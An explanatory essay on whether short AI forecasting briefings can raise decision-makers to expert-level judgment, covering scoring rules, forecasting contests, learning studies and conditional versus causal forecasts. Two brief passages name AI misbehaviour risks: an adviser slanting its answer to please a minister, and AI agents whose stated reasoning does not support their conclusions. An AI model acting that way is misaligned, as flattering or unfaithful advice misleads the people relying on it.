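# Can short AI briefings give decision-makers expert-level judgment?

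## What it means for a briefed person to judge as well as an expert

An AI briefing is advice from an AI model, short enough to read or hear in a few minutes. Suppose a transport minister has ten minutes for one before choosing between charging cars to enter the capital and making its buses free. The minister knows a lot about politics but not much about traffic. Civil servants and outside specialists have always given briefings like this, and the word "briefing" covers theirs too, with or without time for questions. The adviser, meaning the person or model that gives the briefing, can now be a machine, and some people hope this will help governments choose better.

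The minister might get three different things from those ten minutes. The first is a forecast, such as a 70% chance that the charge cuts traffic in the centre by a tenth within a year. The second is the reasons for the forecast, such as what drivers did in other cities that brought in a charge. The third is the ability to answer further questions without the adviser, such as when the mayor calls that afternoon to ask about exempting electric cars.

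A briefing can give someone an expert's estimate without teaching them how to make one. A minister who repeats the adviser's estimate of 70% is as accurate as the adviser on that question, but may have learned nothing about traffic.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post from summer 2026, describes a real briefing of this sort. The blogger asked a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system returned an estimate of 7% with its reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project trying to end them has little time left for trials, few people will keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness, and the US doesn't count colds well enough to show a halving. A rival company's system put the chance at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (a person with a record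 of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) put it at 5–10%.

Anyone who reads that page can quote an expert-level number about colds. But to answer a question about halving flu by 2040, the same reader has to know which of the reasons also apply to flu, because only some do.

### Scoring a forecast

Experts often avoid putting numbers on their forecasts. At a conference reported on by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the tournaments that identified superforecasters, complained that phrases like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Nobody can check such a phrase against what happens, as they could a probability.

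The minister needs a particular kind of probability. A conditional forecast is a probability for an outcome, given that some event or decision happens: the chance that traffic falls if the charge goes ahead, and the chance that it falls if the buses become free. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking what a Democratic win would do to the chances of a stock market crash, and lists conditional forecasting as something AI has yet to show it can do well. One awkwardness is plain from the start. The minister will pick one policy, so the forecast for the other never gets a score. (Another is that what tends to accompany a decision can differ from what the decision causes.)

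The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't". Lower is better. Say the charge goes ahead, and the minister had put 80% on traffic falling by a tenth, 60% on the scheme covering its costs in the first year, and 10% on a court blocking it. Traffic falls, the scheme loses money, and no court steps in. The squared errors are:

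- traffic: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- costs: (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36
- court: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

The three squared errors add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Nearly all of the total comes from the costs question, where the minister was wrong but only mildly confident. Brier scores run from 0, for being certain and right every time, to 1, for being certain and wrong every time. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

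Published scores don't all use this scale. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 as the score of someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. That is double the 0.16 the same person would get on the scale above, because the older tournaments counted both the event and its opposite. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, now reports a "Brier Index" on which higher scores are better. According to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

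A Brier score alone is also weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who faces only questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow can score almost a perfect 0. Astral Codex Ten argues that, in forecasting generally, the only way to tell whether someone is good is to compare them with other people or machines on the same questions.

### The share of the gap closed

That comparison group supplies the expert benchmark: the accuracy of experts, top forecasters or the AI alone on the questions that the briefed people answered. With it, one ratio captures how far a briefing got them:

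share of the gap closed = (unaided score − briefed score) / (unaided score − benchmark score)

Suppose that, on a scale where lower is better, people score 0.25 without a briefing and 0.19 with one, while experts score 0.13. The briefing closed half the gap between unbriefed people and experts, 0.06 out of 0.12.

The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the briefed people had scored 0.10, better than the experts, the ratio would be 0.15/0.12, or 1.25. If the briefing had confused them and they had scored 0.28, it would be −0.25. The ratio is also unreliable when the gap between unaided people and experts is very small. If unaided people score 0.14 and experts 0.13, an improvement of 0.02 gives a ratio of 2, even though an improvement that small could easily be noise.

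AI researchers already use the same measure for a different purpose. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a strong AI model on a weak model's answers and measured how much of the difference between the two the strong model recovered, a ratio they called "performance gap recovered". On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half when trained on labels from a model at GPT-2's level. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) writes the ratio in terms of errors, which suits Brier scores because lower is better for both.

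### Which experts?

Judging "as well as an expert" can be a low standard or a very high one. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) cites Tetlock's 2005 claim that most experts predicted little better than chance. A briefing that only brought the minister up to that level wouldn't be worth ten minutes of the minister's time.

A more recent tournament, on risks to humanity, began in 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 questions that had since been settled. Experts forecasting in their own fields did about as well as superforecasters, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts, instead of relying on one participant, improved accuracy by roughly another standard deviation.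 On those figures, a briefing that brought a member of the public level with a typical expert would close only about two-thirds of the gap to the group's median forecast.

In the same tournament, individual experts failed to beat a simple rule that nothing will change. A one-line briefing ("assume things stay as they are") could in principle have brought the public up to expert level on those questions, but following that rule would not amount to expert judgment.

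The same problem of comparing one with many arises when the benchmark is an AI system. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave superforecasters a better Brier score in October 2025 (0.081) than the best AI model in its sample (0.101). By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A reader commenting on the first report had objected that it compared one AI with the median of a crowd. The objection is fair, but comparing individuals with individuals can also favor the humans. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), posted in December, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots finished almost exactly level, but four of the ten professionals,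 ranked individually, beat every bot.

For a briefing, the most important choice is whether to compare briefed people with experts or with the AI alone. Take the invented numbers again, with 0.25 for unaided people and 0.13 for experts, and suppose the AI scores 0.10 by itself and briefed people score 0.16. The briefed people have closed 75% of the gap to the experts and 60% of the gap to the AI. The government can use the first figure to decide whether the briefing is worth having. The second shows how much was lost between the AI and the listener, and it would exceed 100% if the listener added something.

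*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) provides real data to apply this to. In this small pilot, people in Berkeley worked in teams of three on questions from the betting site Polymarket, and each person entered a forecast. Some teams could consult an AI model. The average Brier score, multiplied by 100, was 14.7 for people without AI, 5.5 for the AI models alone and 3.5 for the market's own prices. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The shares below are calculated from these scores.

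| How people used the AI | People | Score (×100) | Share of the gap to the AI alone | Share of the gap to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took its answer with little added reasoning | 24 | 10.4 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Used it to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 | −1.85 | −1.52 |
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 | 1.18 | 0.97 |

The nine people who went back and forth with the AI beat it on average and fell just short of the market. The nine who wanted a guess confirmed did worse than they would have by flipping a coin. The average for all 42 people, about 13.6, hides these differences and closes only an eighth of the gap to the AI. Oddly, people who mostly took the AI's answer lost half of its advantage, although copying it every time would have closed the whole gap. Because the two groups had only nine people each and were sorted after the fact, these results don't show that arguing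 with an AI improves anyone's forecasting.

### Adopting an answer and acquiring judgment

All the scores so far come from people who could consult the adviser or had just heard from it, so they don't show whether a minister has understood the advice or only copied it well. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out what a test of this would need. People would answer new questions after a delay and without AI, and their results would be compared with those from a stated alternative, such as spending the same time practising without AI. The paper is about checking whether claims are true, but these requirements fit forecasting too.

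One argument that the difference matters, even if an adviser is always a phone call away, appears in the discussion of *Forecasts are not enough*, a LessWrong post: setting up prediction markets on every action a person might take, for every decision, costs far too much, so people who want to have an impact need understanding. AI has weakened the cost objection, since a forecast now takes five minutes and $8. But it hasn't helped a minister who is halfway through a negotiation or doesn't know which question to send.

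Studies of learning with AI show that it can raise people's scores without improving their own ability. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve 12 fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant that already had the solutions. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI did better while they had it, but afterwards they solved 57% of the problems, against 74% for people who had always worked alone. The first experiment may have kept more weak participants in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this, and the difference shrank to 71% against 77%. Participants who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*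 (2026) describes a school trial by Bastani and colleagues with the same pattern. Access to GPT-4 raised students' performance in maths practice by 48%, but they then did 17% worse than the control group on an exam without it.

AI advice can teach people. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Those with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. The test gains lasted among students who had used the AI to explain things. A newcomer learning a technical subject is closer to the minister's position than someone doing fractions, so this result probably deserves more weight here. Still, the test measured what students knew,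 and forecasting requires more than knowledge.

How people talk to the AI also seems to matter, though the evidence is only correlational. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied people solving Connect Four and Othello puzzles in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Players who thought aloud to the assistant tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). The first correlation may arise because people who are already good at such puzzles have more to say about them.

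*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports the experiment closest to forecasting. Its 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was cancerous. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then continued alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another saw probabilities corrected to match its accuracy, and a third saw only its verdicts. All three groups got slightly better at telling the cells apart, but only the first was better calibrated when working alone, meaning that its stated probabilities came closer to how often the cells were cancerous. Its calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' barely changed. An adviser built to maximise the share of the gap closed on the current question could therefore be poor at teaching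 people to give good probabilities on later ones.

### What has to go right

For the minister to judge as well as an expert, even on a single question, several conditions must hold. The adviser's own traffic forecasts must be as good as an expert's. Someone must ask it the right question, which is how the charge would change a measure the minister cares about. The shortened answer must also keep the reasons that matter to the decision. The forecast about colds drew on 212 sources and reached its reader as a percentage and four short reasons, and careless cutting can drop the one reason that would have changed the decision.

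The minister then has to use the answer well, moving far enough from a first hunch when the adviser is right and keeping to it when the adviser is wrong. A score for the minister's final judgment can't show which step failed, but scoring the adviser separately at least distinguishes bad advice from good advice that the minister didn't use well. It's also necessary that nobody slanted the answer to please the minister. An adviser who has heard that the minister favours free buses has a reason to find that they work.

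## How good the AI adviser's own forecasts are

The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that will have a clear answer within a few months. A minister who asks one of them whether a court will block the congestion charge before Christmas can expect a probability estimate about as good as an expert's. There is far less evidence about how accurate these systems are on the minister's bigger question of what the charge will do to the city over ten years.

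### How a forecasting system works

A chatbot will give a probability in seconds, but forecasting systems put the same sort of model through a longer procedure. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how one such system, built at the hedge fund Bridgewater, works. Suppose someone asks this system whether the charge will cut traffic by a tenth within a year.

The model first searches for evidence, choosing each search based on what the last one found. For example, it might read that taxis didn't have to pay another city's charge, then look up how many taxis the capital has. Search matters most when news is recent. The researchers tested the system on 64 questions that closed in August 2025 on a prediction market, a site where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability. Its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, the latter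 worse than answering 50% every time.

Ten copies of the model do this separately. Their answers can differ a lot, because one copy misses an important article or starts from the wrong base rate (how often such things happen in general). Averaging the answers helps because squaring the errors makes big misses count heavily. If one copy says 40% and another says 80%, and traffic does fall, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The squared error of the average forecast, 60%, is only 0.16. If traffic doesn't fall, the average forecast's squared error is also 0.04 lower than the average of the two.

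Averaging the ten forecasts scored 0.114 on questions from ForecastBench, where lower is better. Having another model read all ten and settle on a number scored worse, at 0.117, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Asking it to pick the best of the ten was worse still. A better method was to have the supervising model find the facts on which the ten disagree, look them up, and then revise the forecast. The system uses the revision if the supervisor has high confidence in it and the average otherwise, which brought the score to 0.1125.

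The last step corrects the probability itself. Language models give probabilities too close to 50%, probably as a side effect of training on human feedback, and telling them not to did little good. So the system turns the probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies by √3 and converts back. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, one of 30% becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same. This correction improved the score from 0.114 to 0.108, a bigger gain than the supervisor's. It makes the score worse whenever the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. For example, changing a mistaken 70% to 81% raises its score from 0.49 to 0.66.

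No single line of reasoning produced the final number, so a briefing may give the minister "81%" followed by the reasons of a copy whose forecast was 70%. Even within one run, the stated reasons may not be the ones that led to the forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that AI agents can reach conclusions that their own stated steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to spot in forecasting, where nobody yet knows the right answer.

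### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

On ForecastBench, Alur and colleagues report scores of 0.108 for their system, 0.111 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.145 for the median public forecast. The difference between the first two is well within the noise. If the public had adopted the system's forecasts, it would have closed about 110% of its gap with the superforecasters.

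The system did less well on a harder set of 1,610 questions drawn from busy prediction markets in politics, economics and technology. The market prices scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126, where lower is better. But a combined forecast, with about two-thirds of the weight on the price and one-third on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone. The system's forecasts therefore contained some information that the market prices lacked, and a minister who has both should probably combine them.

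Tests like these use events that have already happened, so a search can turn up the answer. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked information. When they assumed that the system had no skill on the questions with the most suspected leaks, its score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. The 64 live questions avoid this problem. On those, the system scored slightly better than the market's 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to distinguish the two.

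Other systems have since caught up. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind level with superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. Those questions are harder for AI systems than the other half of ForecastBench's questions, which are generated from data series such as share prices.

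*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, disputes the comparison, though the company sells forecasts by human superforecasters and so has an interest in the answer. The human forecasts date from July 2024. The forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute accepts that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

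The company's other complaint, which is more worrying for a minister, is that ForecastBench shows the systems market prices and they may be doing little more than copying them. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) checked the leaderboard in August and found that none of the 527 forecasters reliably beat the price it was given, though the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close. Most policy questions have no market, so an adviser that depended on prices could not help with the congestion charge.

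The Bridgewater system, at least, doesn't seem to depend on market prices. Alur and colleagues blocked it from seeing any prices and tested it on ForecastBench's market questions, where it scored 0.085 against 0.096 for the prices (lower is better). The test covered only 76 questions, but it's the most relevant result here for anyone who wants forecasts about things nobody is betting on.

### The live contests

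Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a cleaner test in which professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. According to Metaculus, the ten professionals in the spring 2026 round had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, so the objection about people working alone doesn't apply. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said.

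For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team, respectively, gave to what happened. A score of zero is a tie. The middle column below gives the average scores from Wilson, and the last column expresses them as the ratio *b*/*h*.

| Round | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for what happened, relative to the humans' |
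|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

The summer result, which Metaculus published on 1 December, is the newest comparison and the best guide to the current gap between humans and AI. The humans' lead is so small that chance alone would produce one at least that large more than nine times out of ten. When Good Judgment wrote its critique, it could still point out that Metaculus's professionals had won every round by a large margin. That changed in September, when *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a narrow win.

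Metaculus reports that in the spring round, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins when they did better. The bots were ahead on questions with numerical answers and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

Forecast quality also depends heavily on which bots a government uses. The team in the table consists of the ten that did best on a separate set of questions. The leading bot by itself scored −4.5 in spring. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.1, according to Wilson, about where the best bots were in 2024. A carefully chosen handful of systems can forecast as well as experts, but a minister who uses whichever chatbot is on the office computer may not be getting one of them.

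The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season on topics such as elections and wars. In spring 2026 humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on the site then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, as Astral Codex Ten reported in July. By 20 August a bot led with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In November, Alexander counted the Cup among the contests in which AI now equals or beats top humans. The fall Cup is still running and ends on 1 January 2027.

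A single Cup involves a lot of luck, so the team contest is better evidence. When Astral Codex Ten looked at the summer standings, it found only two of the ten best humans from spring in the top ten again, and only two of the best bots.

### Does a human judgment add anything?

If the adviser is as good as an expert, the minister may still hope to improve on it by adding their own judgment. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested something close to this on business ventures. They asked which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers recruited 346 managers online, who judged pairs from the same information, and three investors with MBAs, who ranked all the projects under supervision without any technology. Nobody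 could have looked up the answers, because the fundraising hadn't finished.

The human rankings correlated with the actual ranking at between 0.04 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the best human and 50% for random guessing. Neither combining human judgments with the model's nor pooling many forecasts did better than the model alone.

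This differs from the Bridgewater result, where mixing two forecasts beat both. The market price in that test was a strong forecast that drew on different information, while the managers had read the same project descriptions as the model and made less accurate forecasts from them. A minister who knows that the coalition partner is about to walk out has information to add to the adviser's estimate, but a mere feeling about traffic probably wouldn't improve it.

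Thirty projects from one website are a small sample, and three investors are too few to represent their profession. Managers who take online surveys aren't crowdfunding specialists either. Still, the test is closer to a real decision than most, because much of a minister's work is choosing between proposals based on written descriptions.

### Long-term and unusual questions

Typical questions in the spring contest were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by 15 March. ForecastBench's questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Contests need questions like these because the answers must be settled soon and without dispute. Good Judgment objects that its clients ask instead about new risks and situations with little data. The objection is reasonable, even though the company has a commercial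 interest in making it.

Astral Codex Ten expects AI forecasters to beat the average person on questions such as how mass immigration will affect a society over decades, but isn't sure they would beat the smart people a reader already trusts. The blogger also asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, and got answers of 1% and 2.2%. The blogger, whose movement is putting its money and energy into getting such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, but admitted that this looked bad.

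That may well be right, but a minister can say the same about any unwelcome forecast, and nobody can show the minister is wrong without a record of scores on long-term questions.

Good forecasting results in other fields clearly haven't carried over to predicting AI progress. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated its speed every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. This weakness is likely to matter when a government asks an AI adviser about AI policy.

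### Will AI pull ahead?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Astral Codex Ten quotes them as arguing that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy. Even a forecaster who knows that an event has exactly a 70% chance of happening can't get an average Brier score better than 0.21 on it.

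So far the prediction has held. AI has caught up with a team of ten professionals, and nobody has shown it to be meaningfully ahead of such a team. The claim that people are near the limit is harder to judge. The bot team's score rose from −20 to about −1 between mid-2025 and spring 2026, then hardly changed by summer. Two similar scores in a row are consistent with a limit but are weak evidence of one, and most of the questions weren't about geopolitics.

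Election forecasts recently still had room to improve on one strong benchmark, the betting site Polymarket. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races on the day before the vote and reports a score of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). It is unknown whether forecasts could have been more accurate than the superforecasters', and no AI took part. Astral Codex Ten, which usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, expected in July that another year would give a good idea of who is right.

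Whether the AI adviser can beat the best human team matters less to a minister than it seems, because an adviser that is only as good as that team, but answers in minutes, is already much better than what most ministers have.

### When the experts are wrong

Matching the experts helps only to the extent that the experts are right. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a laboratory trial. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three basic tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025.

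The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would finish all three tasks, and 6.6% did. For the group with AI, the median forecast was 27%, but only 5.2% finished. That is about four people, compared with the roughly twenty implied by the forecast. The respondents expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference between the groups. An AI adviser that agreed perfectly with these experts would have greatly exaggerated to a health minister how much the models helped.

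The virologists, who know the laboratory work best, were the least accurate. Their median forecasts were 30% for novices using the internet alone and 40% for novices who also had AI. The superforecasters said 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. Even the superforecasters, who came close on the internet-alone result, were three times too high once AI was added. They were bad at predicting the effect of a change, which is the kind of forecast ministers mostly need.

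## Forecasting what a decision would cause

A minister who asks what traffic will be like if a congestion charge goes ahead can get an accurate forecast and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The minister wants to know what the charge would do to traffic, but a forecaster who takes the question literally will estimate how bad traffic is across all the futures in which the charge goes ahead. If ministers only dare to introduce a charge once the roads are jammed, traffic will be terrible in most of those futures, even if the charge works well.

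Health statistics can mislead in the same way. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight writes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest only that taking the vitamin might reduce the risk a little. Statisticians write P(A | B) for the chance of A when you observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for the chance of A when you bring B about. A conditional forecast gives P(A | B), but the effect of a decision depends on P(A | do(B)).

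Even a careful donor can confuse what a grant would cause with what it would be evidence of. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* points out that asking how likely a project is to succeed "if I fund it" assumes something favorable about the project. The donor wouldn't fund a project that looked likely to fail, so the grant is itself evidence that the project is good.

### The pause that seemed to cause disasters

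FutureSearch, the company whose system forecast the future of colds, gives a more alarming example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. A staff member plays a senior policymaker who must decide whether to back a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models. The staff member asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, how likely AI was to cause an event that did more than $1 billion in damage. Opus 5 put the chance at about 62% if the US passed a pause before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it didn't.

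Opus 5 gave the pause only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its explanation was that the current president and Congress would pass one within weeks only after some enormous shock, which would probably also cause the damage. The forecast therefore does not imply that a pause makes a catastrophe roughly eight times more likely, though most people would read it that way. FutureSearch considers it a well-reasoned conditional forecast and blames the question for the misreading.

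A toy model with invented probabilities gives almost the same numbers, although the law in it has no effect at all:

- A shock happens with probability 0.05.
- The law passes with probability 0.25 after a shock and 0.003 otherwise.
- A disaster happens with probability 0.75 after a shock and 0.05 otherwise, whether or not the law passes.

The law's overall chance of passing is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.003 = 0.01535, or about 1.5%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that there was a shock, given that the law passed:

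P(shock | law) = (0.05 × 0.25) / 0.01535 ≈ 0.81

About four-fifths of the futures with the law are therefore futures with a shock, and the chance of disaster across all of them is

P(disaster | law) ≈ 0.81 × 0.75 + 0.19 × 0.05 ≈ 0.62

Without the law, a shock is much less likely:

P(shock | no law) = (0.05 × 0.75) / 0.98465 ≈ 0.038

P(disaster | no law) ≈ 0.038 × 0.75 + 0.962 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08

Both forecasts are correct. But if someone imposed or blocked the law regardless of events, the chance of disaster would be the same either way: 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.5%.

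A law that works can look just as bad. Suppose the law halves the chance of disaster, both after a shock and without one. The forecast with the law falls from 62% to 31%, which is still four times the forecast without it. A policymaker who compared the forecasts with and without the law would reject it, even though it halves the risk.

The error disappears once everyone knows whether there has been a shock. In the original model, the chance of disaster is 5% without a shock and 75% with one, whether or not the law passes. The two forecasts differed only because the forecaster was unsure whether there had been a shock, which affected both the law and the disaster.

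### FutureSearch's four conditions

FutureSearch sells "decision forecasts", which it designed to estimate a decision's effects. It says they need four conditions, and the toy model helps explain why.

The decider must be a specific person. If a committee decides, the forecaster wonders what would make it agree, and soon returns to imagining shocks. The decider must also supply the context, because anything the decider knows and the forecaster doesn't can distort the forecast. For example, the minister might favour the charge because of a confidential report that the main bridge must close for repairs. An adviser who doesn't know about the closure may misjudge the charge's effects.

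The decision must come soon. If it is two years away, the world can change in the meantime, and the forecaster has to guess which changes would lead to which choice. The decision must also be hard to reverse. If the minister can reject the charge in March and introduce it in April, a forecast for "no charge in March" is partly a forecast for a city with a charge, and the options will look more alike than they are.

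When these conditions hold, the company gives its usual forecaster the list of options and an instruction that begins "Imagine you are in the room with the decision maker". The forecaster must treat each option as a separate hypothetical and count everything that follows from it, including other people's reactions. For instance, a large public grant may persuade other funders to join in. The method uses no formal causal model. FutureSearch reasons that people give this kind of advice in conversation without one, so an AI forecaster should be able to as well.

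Grants fit the four conditions well because the money doesn't come back. Most big government decisions don't fit them. Congress, for example, has hundreds of members, who could pass a pause next year or repeal it the year after, and FutureSearch admits that it didn't fix its own opening example. Yet its user guide, *Forecast a Decision*, recommends the tool whenever someone decides the "if", including "a regulator or a government", which is much broader than the four conditions allow. The congestion charge falls in between, because the minister can decide soon and explain the context, but the next minister can scrap the scheme.

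### Does it work?

The underlying forecaster has a good record on ordinary questions. FutureSearch reports a score of 0.116 on 2,386 questions that have since been settled, compared with 0.120 for Opus 5 alone (lower is better). But those questions were about what will happen, and the company's published results include no scores for forecasts of what a decision would cause.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* is the main demonstration of this kind of forecasting, but it won't have a result for two years. The system assessed 18 proposals for AI safety work at three funding levels each, and running it cost $57 in total. It gave the campaign group ControlAI a 39% chance of getting 250 parliamentarians to back its statements by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, and a 70% chance if the donor gave $1 million.

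FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to a Claude agent with the same instruction and background. One was the GPAI Policy Lab's plan to develop technical proofs of how an AI model was trained. Claude put its chance of success without the donor's money at 28%, while FutureSearch's system had put it at 11%. That 17-point gap is slightly larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected a full grant of $2.47 million to add. Claude had found favourable evidence that the other system missed, but FutureSearch thought it was too optimistic about ControlAI because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. Nobody yet knows which forecasts were better.

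FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* tests whether the system gives the same answer twice. FutureSearch asked how replacing the chief executive at each of eight large companies would change earnings per share three years later, then asked the same questions again. For seven of the eight, the two estimates were within 30 cents of each other. The test is useful because an estimate that changed with every run would be worthless, but a consistently biased forecaster would also pass it.

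Another check in that study, however, suggests that presenting a question as a decision can itself change the forecast. The system forecast that Boeing would earn $7.13 a share if the board kept its chief executive and $5.93 if it didn't. When asked for an ordinary forecast with no mention of a decision, it gave $5.93. Mentioning the decision had therefore moved the forecast by $1.20, as much as the estimated effect of firing the chief executive. At Intuit, Adobe and Tesla, the shift was even larger than the estimated effect. FutureSearch finds the shifts reassuring because they are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. But most of the estimated effects are also small compared with that uncertainty, and a board would be paying to learn those effects.

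The answers also depend on exactly what the options are. An earlier study, FutureSearch's *Fire the CEO*, estimated that appointing a particular insider would raise Adobe's share price by 3.4% within a year. The later study estimated that dismissing the chief executive and then searching for a successor would lower the price by about 3% over three years. Both could be right, since these are different decisions. If a minister asks about "free buses" without saying when they would start or who would pay, the adviser has to decide which policy to assess.

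### Only one option ever happens

A few years of scores won't settle the matter, because the estimated effect of the charge can't be scored. It is the difference between the two forecasts, and if the minister brings in the charge, nobody will ever see the same city without it.

Scoring only the option that happens can reward the wrong forecaster. In the toy model, one forecaster might give a 62% chance of disaster if the law passes, while another gives 8.5%, the correct answer for someone who could impose the law regardless of events. If scorers count only cases where the law passes, the first forecaster will average a Brier score of about 0.24 and the second about 0.52. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster would win a conditional forecasting contest despite misleading policymakers.

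Paying people to forecast accurately doesn't reveal what a decision would cause. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. Bettors may have thought that planes would clash and the war would escalate, or that leaders bold enough to declare a no-fly zone would also be bold enough to send in tanks. The prices would be the same in either case, so they don't show how much the no-fly zone itself would raise the risk of a launch.

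Letting the market make the decision creates a further problem, which Dynomight illustrates with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People bet on each coin landing heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other gets their money back. Coin A is the better choice given what people know now, but B is the better bet if others may discover which way it lands before the market closes. Someone who bets on B wins if it always lands heads and probably gets a refund if it always lands tails. When someone ran this market on the betting site Manifold, people bid B far above A.

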